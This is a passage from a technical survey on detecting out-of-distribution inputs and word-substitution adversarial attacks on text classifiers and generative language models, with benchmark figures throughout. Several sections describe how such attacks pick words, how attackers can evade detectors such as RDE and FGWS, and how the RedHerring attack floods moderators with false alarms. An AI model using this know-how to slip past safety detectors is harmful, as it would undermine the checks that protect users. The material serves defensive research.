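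Baran and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. They trained a classifier on news headlines of about ten words and used three collections of reviews as far-OOD texts. MSP had an AUROC of 97% on IMDB and 95% on Yelp (133 words), but only 84% on SST-2, whose texts also average about ten words. Baran and colleagues attribute the lower figure to SST-2's short texts, but the close match in length with the headlines may matter just as much, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

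Vocabulary also reveals which dataset a text came from. Arora and colleagues trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on both ID and OOD texts. It distinguished the review datasets with an AUROC of at least 99.8% on every pair. On held-out news classes it reached only 72.0%, less than MSP achieved without seeing any OOD texts. A detector can therefore score high on the review pairs using only common words.

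Word order seems to have little effect on these detectors. When Baran and colleagues shuffled words among headlines within each known class, no score had an AUROC above 68%, although a person would see at once that the shuffled headlines were nonsense.

Holding out classes removes most of these clues. When Chen and colleagues do this, ID and OOD texts average 30 and 29 words for news, and 8 and 9 words for CLINC150. Detection also becomes much harder, as Zhou and colleagues found when they withheld classes.

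The choice of held-out classes still affects the score. On the same news dataset, nearest-neighbor distances from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base had an AUROC of 80% in Baran and colleagues' test and 92% in Uppaal and colleagues'. The two groups held out different sections and prepared the data differently, so neither figure is a general measure of how hard it is to detect unseen news topics.

### Stricter benchmarks since 2024

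In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to a vague definition of semantic shift. Working mainly with images, they found that some benchmarks are trivial and others include practically undetectable OOD examples. The choice of OOD data affected results more than the choice of detector did.

Newer image benchmarks are designed to remove the easy clues. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes ID and OOD classes from the same dataset, because detectors react more to changes in appearance than to changes in class. It splits closely related classes between ID and OOD, so a Dalmatian may be ID and a Great Pyrenees OOD. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds "adjacent" OOD tests, in which the ID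 and OOD images may show the same face with different expressions.

Recent papers on new detectors increasingly report near-OOD results separately. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) concentrates on near-OOD classes because the older far-OOD tests are less representative of practice. Its method is competitive on those older tests but not always the best. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows a protocol that removes images appearing in both the ID and OOD sets. For ImageNet, its near and far groups are based on how hard detection proved to be, not on similarity of meaning, so a dataset's group may depend partly on which detectors people had tried.

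For text, *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for training text classifiers, divides its OOD tests into four levels:

| Level | Source of the OOD texts |
|---|---|
| Close | Held-out classes from the same broad category as the known ones |
| Mid | Held-out classes from other categories in the same dataset |
| Far | Another dataset on a different subject |
| Very far | Computer-generated gibberish |

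The close level requires a dataset whose classes are already grouped into categories. Each level contributes equally to the test set, but an average over the levels can still hide a weakness. For example, a detector that caught every far and very-far text but only 60% of the others would catch 80% overall.

Li and colleagues estimate how much detectors could still improve on a benchmark. They train a linear classifier on the features of labeled ID and OOD images, and treat its performance on new images as an approximate upper limit for any detector that uses those features. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of unseen classes, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC even with the largest model they tested. The best practical detectors scored lower than the classifier, largely because they lacked information about which features to use.

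## Detecting word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. The altered text keeps its subject, source and approximate length, so a detector can't use most of the clues that make datasets easy to tell apart. It has to rely on odd word choices or on changes that the substitutions cause in the classifier's features.

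### Words instead of pixels

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see. A word either stays the same or becomes a different word, and readers can see the change. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, therefore describe a text attack as a search for the most similar text that gets a different label:

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \text{SIM}(x, x_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(x)$$

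The similarity SIM might compare sentence vectors or count edited characters. Neither guarantees that the new text is grammatical.

Most text attacks search by trial and error because a word cannot be changed slightly in the direction of a gradient. The attacks that Colombo and colleagues collected needed about 800 attempts on average. This also limits the defender, since Lee and colleagues' input perturbation cannot shift words the way it shifts pixels.

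### How the attacks pick their words

TextFooler deletes each word in turn to see how much the classifier's prediction changes. Starting with the most influential word, it tries replacements with similar word vectors until the label changes. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. For each word, it finds the synonym that most reduces the probability of the correct class, then ranks these replacements by that drop and by the original word's influence on the prediction. BAE hides a word and uses BERT to predict others that fit the gap. The predicted words may not be synonyms of the original, since "good" and "bad" fit many of the same gaps.

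The table shows how these attacks affected a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews in tests by Yoo and colleagues. The classifier's accuracy was 91.9% before the attacks. TF-adjusted is TextFooler with stricter limits.

| Attack | Sentence similarity required | Accuracy after the attack | Average queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.84 | 0.6% | 558 |
| PWWS | None | 3% | 1,681 |
| BAE | 0.94 | 34% | 455 |
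| TF-adjusted | 0.98 | 84.2% | 298 |

(The main text of the same paper gives 0.5 as TextFooler's sentence threshold, but the appendix lists 0.5 as the threshold for individual words.) The stricter the similarity requirement, the more often the attack fails.

### Rare words as a clue

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2020) reports that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. On IMDB, the words that PWWS replaced had an average log frequency of 6.9 in the training data. Their substitutes averaged 5.0, making them about seven times rarer, even excluding substitutes that never occur there. Replacing random words with random synonyms produced an even larger drop, by a factor of about 25. The rarity therefore seems to come mostly from the synonym lists, because most words in running text are common and most of their synonyms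 are less common.

Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), reverses the swaps:

1. Find every word whose log frequency in the training data is below a threshold $\delta$.
2. Replace it with the most frequent of its WordNet synonyms and nearest neighbors in a space of word vectors, provided that this word is more common than the original.
3. Run the classifier on the original text $X$ and the new text $X'$. If $y$ is the label it gave $X$, flag the text when

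$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

In one example, RoBERTa rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which are only loose synonyms, and the label became negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, which restored the original rating.

Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of normal validation texts. It then caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks on IMDB and 65.6% on SST-2. DISP, an earlier detector built from two BERT models, caught 66.2% and 59.6% at similar false-alarm rates.

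An attacker could try to evade FGWS by avoiding rare words. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much weaker because fewer substitutes were available. But BAE largely evades FGWS even without this restriction. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on IMDB, FGWS had an AUROC of 87.1% against TextFooler but only 70.9% against BAE.

### A common benchmark

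Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to generate attacks for 5,000 IMDB reviews, so they released a benchmark of ready-made attacked texts. It covers the four attacks above, four classifiers and four datasets: IMDB, SST-2, AG-News (news by topic) and Yelp (restaurant reviews). For their main tests, they split the test texts into two groups, attacked one and used the other as normal data. They kept only attacks that changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

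Real attackers sometimes fail to fool the classifier. When Yoo and colleagues included failed attempts, detection dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted. Missing these attempts is less serious, because the classifier still labels the texts correctly and some are almost identical to the originals.

### A nearly singular covariance

Yoo and colleagues tested a reduced version of Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector. It fits a Gaussian to the last-layer features of each class and scores a text by its log-likelihood under the predicted class rather than the nearest one. It omits the input perturbation and the learned layer weights, which would have required attacked examples for training, and gives each class its own covariance instead of sharing one across classes. The results therefore do not show how well the full method performs.

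The covariance matrices of BERT and RoBERTa features were nearly singular, with smallest eigenvalues of around $10^{-12}$. The Mahalanobis distance divides by these eigenvalues, and Yoo and colleagues calculate that an error of a thousandth in the estimated mean could be magnified to the order of a billion. The typical effect should be far milder than this worst case, because the sampling error along a direction shrinks with the spread of the data in that direction. Rounding may matter more, because a variance of $10^{-12}$ means a standard deviation of one millionth, close to the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Shrinkage, which helped with few-shot intent detection, would be one remedy.

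### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues instead proposed *robust density estimation* (RDE), which changes the Gaussian fit in two ways. It first reduces the 768 features to 100 by kernel PCA. Kernel PCA keeps the principal components with the most variance after a nonlinear transformation of the features, which it never has to compute explicitly because it needs only the similarity between pairs of texts:

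$$k(z, z') = \exp(-a\,\|z-z'\|^2)$$

The second change reduces the effect of outliers among the training texts, which can shift the mean and inflate the covariance. The *minimum covariance determinant* method looks for the subset of $h$ training texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the texts that fill the smallest ellipsoid. Yoo and colleagues keep slightly more than half of the texts in each class and estimate the mean and covariance from only those.

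For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the plain Gaussian had an AUROC of 94.5%. Ordinary PCA raised it to 95.2%, kernel PCA to 96.8%, and the robust covariance estimate to 97.7%. Discarding narrow directions helps here because an attack moves an ordinary text toward another known class, and the classes differ mainly in the wide directions. In intent detection, by contrast, unfamiliar requests stood out mostly in the narrow directions.

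### Results and the trouble with short texts

The table shows AUROCs for BERT under TextFooler. The last column is the share of attacks that RDE catches when it flags 10% of normal texts.

| Dataset (median words) | Perplexity | FGWS | Gaussian | RDE | Caught by RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (161) | 76.9% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Yelp (152) | 76.6% | 87.0% | 66.5% | 96.4% | 97.9% |
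| AG-News (44) | 91.0% | 84.2% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| SST-2 (16) | 73.1% | 73.6% | 79.8% | 87.7% | 66.1% |

RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. The plain Gaussian's AUROC dropped sharply on Yelp only with BERT. With RoBERTa, it was 96.3% on Yelp, less than a percentage point below RDE's.

On SST-2, RDE misses a third of the attacks even though it flags a tenth of the normal reviews. FGWS does better there against PWWS, catching 79.9% of attacks to RDE's 54.3%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that SST-2 is hard because its texts are short, though no experiment varies length alone. Their explanation is plausible, since one swap may be enough to change the label of a 16-word review and leaves little evidence to detect.

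Another possibility is that some attacks on SST-2 change the review's actual sentiment. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers relabel attacked reviews. The workers judged that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the BAE attacks on SST-2 that the paper's detector missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. In one missed example, BAE had replaced "bright" with "bad". The classifier correctly labeled that review negative, so it isn't an adversarial example.

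For TextFooler, the workers saw a changed sentiment in 36.0% of the missed SST-2 attacks and 12.9% of the caught ones. Weighting these figures by the detection rate gives about 20% of all TextFooler attacks on SST-2, compared with about 25% on Yelp. Changed sentiment therefore explains many individual misses, but not why TextFooler is harder to detect on SST-2 than on Yelp.

### Attacks that continue past the decision boundary

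Ordinary text attacks, like some of the image attacks described earlier, stop just across the decision boundary. Yin and colleagues found that RDE mostly caught attacks that left the classifier's top two classes with similar probabilities. MSP can detect such attacks without estimating density, but Yoo and colleagues had not compared RDE with it. When Yin and colleagues did, MSP matched or beat RDE in most tests with ordinary attacks.

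They then let the attacks continue until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. For BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, the table gives AUROC, followed by the share of attacks caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Attack stops when the label changes | Attack continues to 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 72.4% / 31.2% | 80.6% / 41.9% |
| FGWS | 76.5% / 62.9% | 77.9% / 61.8% |
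| MSP | 88.0% / 64.0% | 81.9% / 31.2% |
| RDE | 86.5% / 62.9% | 81.5% / 31.9% |
| ADDMU | 88.8% / 67.1% | 88.0% / 62.0% |

RDE's catch rate halved, although its AUROC fell by only five points. Yin and colleagues wrongly describe this as worse than random guessing because RDE's F1 fell below 50%, to 45%. A random detector that flags 10% of a balanced test set has an F1 of about 17%, and RDE's AUROC of 81.5% is far above chance.

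Extending the attacks did not make the texts much worse. Crowd workers rated how well the attacks on SST-2 preserved meaning on a five-point scale, giving the ordinary attacks an average of 3.96 and the extended ones 3.90.

Yin and colleagues' ADDMU looks for instability that a confident prediction can hide. It measures how much the classifier's probabilities vary over ten runs with Monte Carlo dropout. It also masks random words in 100 copies of the text and measures how far the probability of the original label falls. ADDMU converts both measurements to p-values by comparing them with measurements from normal texts, then combines the p-values. ADDMU performed much better against the extended attacks, but it runs the classifier over a hundred times per text, and Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on attacked validation texts.

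Yoo and colleagues had already tried a similar attack on IMDB, where RDE's performance seemed to drop less. Against TextFooler, its AUROC fell from 97.7% to 94.7% on BERT and from 98.6% to 92.9% on RoBERTa. They reported only AUROCs, so it's unclear whether the catch rate fell as steeply as on SST-2. Perplexity and FGWS improved because the attack had to change more words. Against the extended PWWS attack on RoBERTa, FGWS overtook RDE, with an AUROC of 95.3% to RDE's 92.0%.

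They also tested a partial repair, fine-tuning the classifier for five steps to be as uncertain as possible about 80 attacked texts of the ordinary kind. This moves such texts away from the classes and back toward the boundary. RDE's AUROC against the extended TextFooler attack rose from 94.7% to 95.6% on BERT and from 92.9% to 94.5% on RoBERTa, with almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy. However, the repair requires attacked examples, and RDE's ability to work without them is one of its main advantages.

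Yoo and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade RDE by attacking its likelihood score. They did not run that attack, but approximated it by altering texts until the classifier assigned 99% confidence to the wrong class. These texts evaded RDE but had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. An attack that optimized the likelihood might need fewer visible changes, as image attacks designed for a particular detector did.

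### Detectors since 2023

Colombo and colleagues kept the idea of measuring how far a text lies from its predicted class but dropped the Gaussian. Their score, *halfspace-mass depth*, cuts the feature space in two at random many times and counts the share of the class's $n$ training texts that fall on the same side as the input:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_H\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) \in H\}\Big]$$

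Here $H$ is a random half of the space that contains $f(x)$. A text at the edge of the class often has few training texts on its side of the split, so its depth is low. Over nine attacks and three datasets, the depth score had an average AUROC of 92.0% on BERT, compared with 88.8% for a Mahalanobis distance on the same features. When both were set to catch 90% of attacks, the depth score flagged 32.1% of normal texts and the Mahalanobis distance flagged 49.7%. But the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 32.3% when Colombo and colleagues computed it from the logits, so most of the depth score's advantage on normal texts depends on the choice of layer. Their Mahalanobis baseline also lacks RDE's kernel PCA and robust covariance.

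They argue that the depth score resists gradient-based attacks because it is not differentiable. This offers limited protection for text, where attacks such as TextFooler don't use gradients.

Several other detectors alter the text and check how the classifier responds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, mask words one at a time, let a masked language model fill the gaps, and count how often the label changes. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, mask up to 20 important words separately and measure how far the text's vector moves. The vector moved about twice as far on average for attacked texts, even when they masked random words. Their detector is trained on labeled attacks and was 86 to 92% accurate against TextFooler, but it does not always transfer to other attacks.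 When trained on an attack that introduces typos, it had an F1 of 64.9% on a BERT-based word attack, slightly below the 66.7% that flagging every text would score on a balanced test set.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a model that learned during pretraining to recognize words that another model had swapped into a text. Their detector masks the five words that ELECTRA finds most suspicious and runs the classifier on the text before and after. The score is the squared change in the probability of the original label. It needs no attacked examples and no access to the classifier's features. Zhu and colleagues reran earlier detectors on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, including WDR, which deletes each word in turn and learns from the classifier's reactions. These are AUROCs for BERT under TextFooler, with the time to process 2,444 news texts:

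| Detector | IMDB | AG-News | Yelp | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 94.4% | 93.5% | 65.1% | 40.6 s |
| RDE | 96.6% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 63.9 s |
| WDR | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 384.1 s |
| RTD-Guard | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 35.3 s |

These tests omit SST-2, although it was the hardest dataset for RDE. Masking five words would remove almost a third of a typical SST-2 review, so normal reviews might also lose the words that decide their label. The attacks come from the ready-made benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues assume that attacked texts lie just beyond the decision boundary. An attacker could move texts further past that boundary, or use the publicly available ELECTRA model to reject substitutes that look suspicious.

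### Attacks that trigger false alarms

An attacker may also want the detector to flag too much. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) adds words to a text until the detector flags it, while keeping the classifier's label correct. Human moderators who see many warnings about correctly classified texts might stop trusting the detector or switch it off. The attack requires the confidence scores of both systems but no access to their internals.

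On IMDB reviews with a RoBERTa classifier, FGWS flagged about 8% of the original reviews and 78% of the altered ones. The classifier's accuracy rose from 95.1% to 98.9%. Averaged over all datasets and classifiers, the share of texts that passed unflagged fell by 62 percentage points for FGWS and 39 for WDR. Flags on altered texts whose label is still right are false alarms under the usual definition, though one could argue that they are correct because somebody did tamper with the text. Either way, they take up a moderator's time.

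Rusert reduces the problem by checking the classifier's confidence, which requires no retraining and restores detection accuracy to as much as 80%. But if such a check dismisses warnings whenever the classifier is confident, it would also help attackers who push their texts well past the decision boundary.

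## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to generative language models

A program that summarizes news has no list of classes. It learns from pairs of texts, an article $x$ and its summary $y$, and writes each new summary one token at a time:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Most of the detectors described so far need something that a generative language model lacks, such as class means from which to measure a distance. Treating every token in the vocabulary as a class can produce hundreds of thousands of classes. The model chooses among them at every step, and one bad choice can lead to others. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a summarizer on BBC articles and then gave it CNN articles. A common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

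In-distribution is also harder to define for a large language model. The training data may be secret and cover much of the web, and training usually has several stages with different data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the fine-tuning data as the reference. A recipe is then OOD for a model fine-tuned on legal documents, even though the model probably saw many recipes during pretraining. This definition works for a model with one task but gives little guidance for a general-purpose chatbot. Most of the results below come from models with a narrow task.

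### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Without class labels, one can still use the marginal distance, measured from the mean of all the training texts. The trouble is that many directions in the feature space have nothing to do with the task. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed a correction, originally for classifiers. They subtract the marginal distance from the distance to each class, so that the Gaussian for all the training data serves as a *background*:

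$$\text{RMD}_c(x) = d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x)$$

Here $d_c^2$ is the usual squared distance to class $c$, and $d_0^2$ is the marginal distance, with covariance $\Sigma_0$. The score is the smallest of these differences over the classes. To see what it measures, take the logarithm of each Gaussian density and subtract:

$$\log p_c(x) - \log p_0(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

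The last term is the same for every input, so relative distance ranks inputs in the same order as a likelihood ratio. A high score means the input fits the background better than it fits any class.

For a generative model, the training texts replace the class, and a broad collection of other texts serves as the background. Suppose there are two features, one for subject and one for style. The task Gaussian has mean (0, 0) and a variance of 1 for both features. The background Gaussian has mean (6, 0) and a variance of 9 for subject and 1 for style.

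| Text | Squared distance to task | Squared distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news article, (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| News article in an odd style, (0, 4) | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| Recipe, (3, 0) | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The plain distance ranks the oddly written article as more abnormal than the recipe. Style varies equally in both Gaussians, so its contribution cancels in the relative distance, and only the recipe stands out. Real features may have hundreds of such shared directions. If they were exactly Gaussian, 500 of them would add about 500 to the squared distance of a typical text, with a standard deviation of about 32. The recipe's extra 9 would be too small to detect against that variation.

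Ren, Fort and colleagues simulated data of this kind, with one informative direction and many shared ones, and the subtraction raised the AUROC from 83.1% to 100%. On real images, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%. Only the 120 directions with the most variance separated the two sets. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the low-variance directions more useful, but their OOD inputs were images of house numbers, which differ from the training photographs far more than CIFAR-10 does.

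For BERT without fine-tuning, replacing the plain distance with the relative distance raised the AUROC on CLINC150 from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning on the intents, the relative distance no longer helped, reaching 97.6% against 97.9% for the plain distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning with labels removes most of the uninformative directions. The correction should therefore matter most for models that were never trained with class labels.

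The subtraction used in the relative distance does not correct a poor covariance estimate. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance itself. This adjustment raised the plain distance's average AUROC on near-OOD images from 68.8% to 79.8% and also improved the relative distance.

The relative distance can also miss a text that is about equally abnormal by both of the distances it compares. A text at (0, 40) in the example would be very abnormal in style, with squared distances of 1,600 and 1,604, but its relative distance would still be −4, the same as for an ordinary article.

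### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues applied the relative distance to encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. They averaged the encoder's last-layer vectors over the input tokens to get one input vector, and the decoder's vectors over the generated tokens to get one output vector. Input and output vectors each have their own pair of Gaussians, one for the task and one for the background. For the summarizer, they fitted the task Gaussians to 10,000 BBC articles and their reference summaries, and the background Gaussians to 10,000 web pages and the model's summaries of them.

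The table gives AUROCs for four OOD sets. The first two contain news from other publishers, and the others contain personal stories from Reddit and casual dialogues.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Plain distance, input | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Relative distance, input | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
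| Plain distance, output | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Relative distance, output | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Logistic regression, input | 99.7% | 95.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Perplexity, which here measures how predictable each word of a summary was to the model that wrote it, did worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs from CNN and Daily Mail. This is because the model's summaries of those articles were more predictable than its summaries of BBC articles. A stock sentence about image copyright can be very predictable and still useless as a summary.

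The logistic regression is a small classifier trained to tell BBC articles from the web pages. It detected the most unfamiliar inputs, but it scored other publishers' news about the same as Reddit stories and dialogues. The relative distance scored other publishers' news between the BBC articles and the Reddit stories and dialogues. That ordering is useful if the system should still summarize the CNN articles it can summarize well.

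For English-to-French translation, the relative distance on inputs had an AUROC of 95.7% on the Koran and 96.9% on film subtitles, but only 38.9% on legal texts. Failing to flag the legal texts is hardly a fault, because they shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well.

The evidence on perplexity in translation is contradictory. Ren, Luo and colleagues found that perplexity had an AUROC of 34.3% on computing texts and 35.9% on subtitles. When Hofmann and colleagues trained their own translation model on the same corpus, it reached 91.3% on both. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity suits translation because a source sentence allows few correct outputs, whereas an article has many good summaries. This would explain why perplexity did better on translation than on summaries in their tests, but not why the earlier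 translation results were so poor. The two translation models differed in training length and optimizer, among other things.

### Selective generation

A system that refuses every OOD input will refuse many it could have handled. Ren, Luo and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the quality of each output, so that the system could withhold only the bad ones. They call this *selective generation*. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the median of each summary's three ratings as its true quality.

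The next table shows how well each score's ranking agreed with the ratings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, summed as percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, perplexity correlates somewhat with summary quality, but the distance barely does. On the dialogues, perplexity's correlation with quality fell to 0.068. The distance predicts quality well on the mixture largely because it separates the datasets, and the summarizer does worse on some of them than on others. The two scores therefore complement each other.

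Percentile ranks put perplexity and distance on the same scale. A summary with a higher perplexity than 30% of the others and a larger distance than 90% of them gets a combined score of 120. When the system withheld summaries from the highest score down, it removed those of Reddit stories and dialogues first. Nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries remained until it had withheld about 30% of the total. However, percentile ranks depend on the mix of inputs. If only BBC articles arrive, some of them will still rank highest, so a deployed system should compute the ranks against a fixed reference set.

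In translation, the combined score had a correlation of 0.361 with an automatic measure of quality, compared with 0.286 for perplexity. It also did slightly better than COMET (0.336), a separate network trained on human judgments of translations. The distance alone was less useful here, beating perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of the translations.

### Attention pooling in AP-OOD

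Averaging the token vectors can hide the fact that a text is abnormal. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens and two features. In a normal text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an abnormal text, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both tokens of the abnormal text are far from those of a normal text, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them.

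Their method, AP-OOD, starts from the Mahalanobis distance written as a sum over directions,

$$d^2 = \sum_{j} \big(w_j^\top \bar z - w_j^\top \mu\big)^2$$

where $\bar z$ is the average token vector and $\mu$ the training mean. It then replaces the single average with a separate weighted average for each direction:

$$\bar z_j = \sum_{s} a_{js}\, z_s, \qquad a_{js} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^\top z_s)}{\sum_{r} \exp(\beta\, w_j^\top z_r)}$$

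A token $z_s$ that points along $w_j$ gets more weight. AP-OOD pools all training tokens in the same way to obtain a reference point $\mu_j$ for each direction.

In the example, with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens of a normal text have inner products of 2 and −2 with $w$, so their weights are 98% and 2%, and their weighted average has an inner product of 1.93. Both tokens of an abnormal text have an inner product of 0, and so does any weighted average of them, so the two texts now differ clearly. With $\beta = 0$, all weights are equal, and the method reduces to the ordinary distance if it uses as many directions as there are features and the texts have equal lengths.

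AP-OOD learns the directions from normal texts alone while the language model stays frozen. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(x_i) - \sum_j \log \|w_j\|^2$$

The second term is necessary because setting every $w_j$ to zero would otherwise make all the distances zero.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on the same BBC summarizer. With input tokens, its FPR95 on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 12.9%, compared with 92.2% for the plain distance and 74.2% for the best rival, Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map normal inputs close to one point. Much of the large average gain on summarization reported earlier comes from this dataset, since detection of Reddit stories and dialogues was already almost perfect. Deep SVDD did better on Newsroom articles with output tokens, where it accepted 20.7% of the OOD texts and AP-OOD accepted 28.2%.

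These figures involve no background data, which the relative distance uses. When Hofmann and colleagues gave the detectors up to 10,000 web texts to learn from, AP-OOD had a higher AUROC than both the relative distance and the logistic regression at every number of texts they tried.

Its gains on translation were small, and it still failed to detect some OOD sets. On newstest2014, a set of news sentences, the FPR95 was 95.1% with input tokens, no better than guessing. The training corpus comes from the same series of translation competitions as newstest2014, so it is doubtful whether a detector should flag these sentences.

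### LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters

The models in these tests were small by later standards. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of larger ones, Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. LLaMA has only a decoder, in which each token's vector depends on that token and the ones before it. The researchers used the last token's vector as the features because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text.

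Far-OOD texts were easy to detect. With film reviews or newsgroup posts as the normal data, both the Mahalanobis distance and a cosine score had AUROCs of at least 99% at every model size, without fine-tuning. MSP and the energy score did much worse. The study computed these two scores from the probability of the first token of each class name, and a model that has not learned the task may not be about to write a class name.

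For a near-OOD test, they took the banking and travel requests in CLINC150 and treated half the intents in each domain as unknown. The table gives the FPR95 of the cosine score.

| Model | Banking | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 58.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 billion | 51.4% | 73.0% |
| 30 billion | 42.4% | 52.3% |
| 65 billion | 20.0% | 7.6% |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned on the known intents | 14.7% | 4.9% |

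Larger models were much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but fine-tuning the smallest model helped more than using one nine times larger. Liu, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned it to generate the name of the intent as ordinary text. On film reviews, this method harmed detection less than adding a classification layer did.

They conclude that cosine is the best score for large language models, which is true mainly when training examples are scarce. With all the training data, the fine-tuned model's AUROC on banking was 96.4% with cosine and 95.8% with the Mahalanobis distance, and on travel the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better. With one example per intent, cosine reached about 91% in both domains, while the Mahalanobis distance fell to 50%. Each example is then its own class mean, so all deviations are zero and the estimated covariance is zero. Shrinkage toward the average variance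 cannot help, because that average is also zero.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute cosine's success to the more even spread of LLaMA's features. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 requests was 0.47 in LLaMA and 0.999 in RoBERTa, where the features of all texts point in almost the same direction. LLaMA's features are still far from evenly spread, which would give an average near zero. The explanation also applies only to cosine, because the Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean and rescales every direction.

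### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Generative models also assign probabilities to text, which makes a likelihood ratio possible without any Gaussians. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compare the probability of a text under the original, or *base*, model with its probability under the fine-tuned one:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

A high score marks the text as OOD. A rare name with a probability of 1/10,000 under both the base and fine-tuned models adds nothing to the score. A legal term whose probability rises from 1/1,000 to 1/50 during fine-tuning lowers the score by $\log 20$, or about 3. Gangal and colleagues had used the same kind of ratio with much smaller models, including a background model trained on randomly altered requests. The base model models ordinary language far better than that background model, and anyone who has fine-tuned a model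 already has both models needed for the ratio.

The ratio also removes most of the bias toward short texts that affects total log probability. With newsgroup posts as the normal data and short film reviews as OOD, the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, while the ratio reached 100%. On intent data, which is harder, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared it with their rerun of Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. These are AUROCs, with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters for the two likelihood scores:

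| Dataset | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis distance, with intent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

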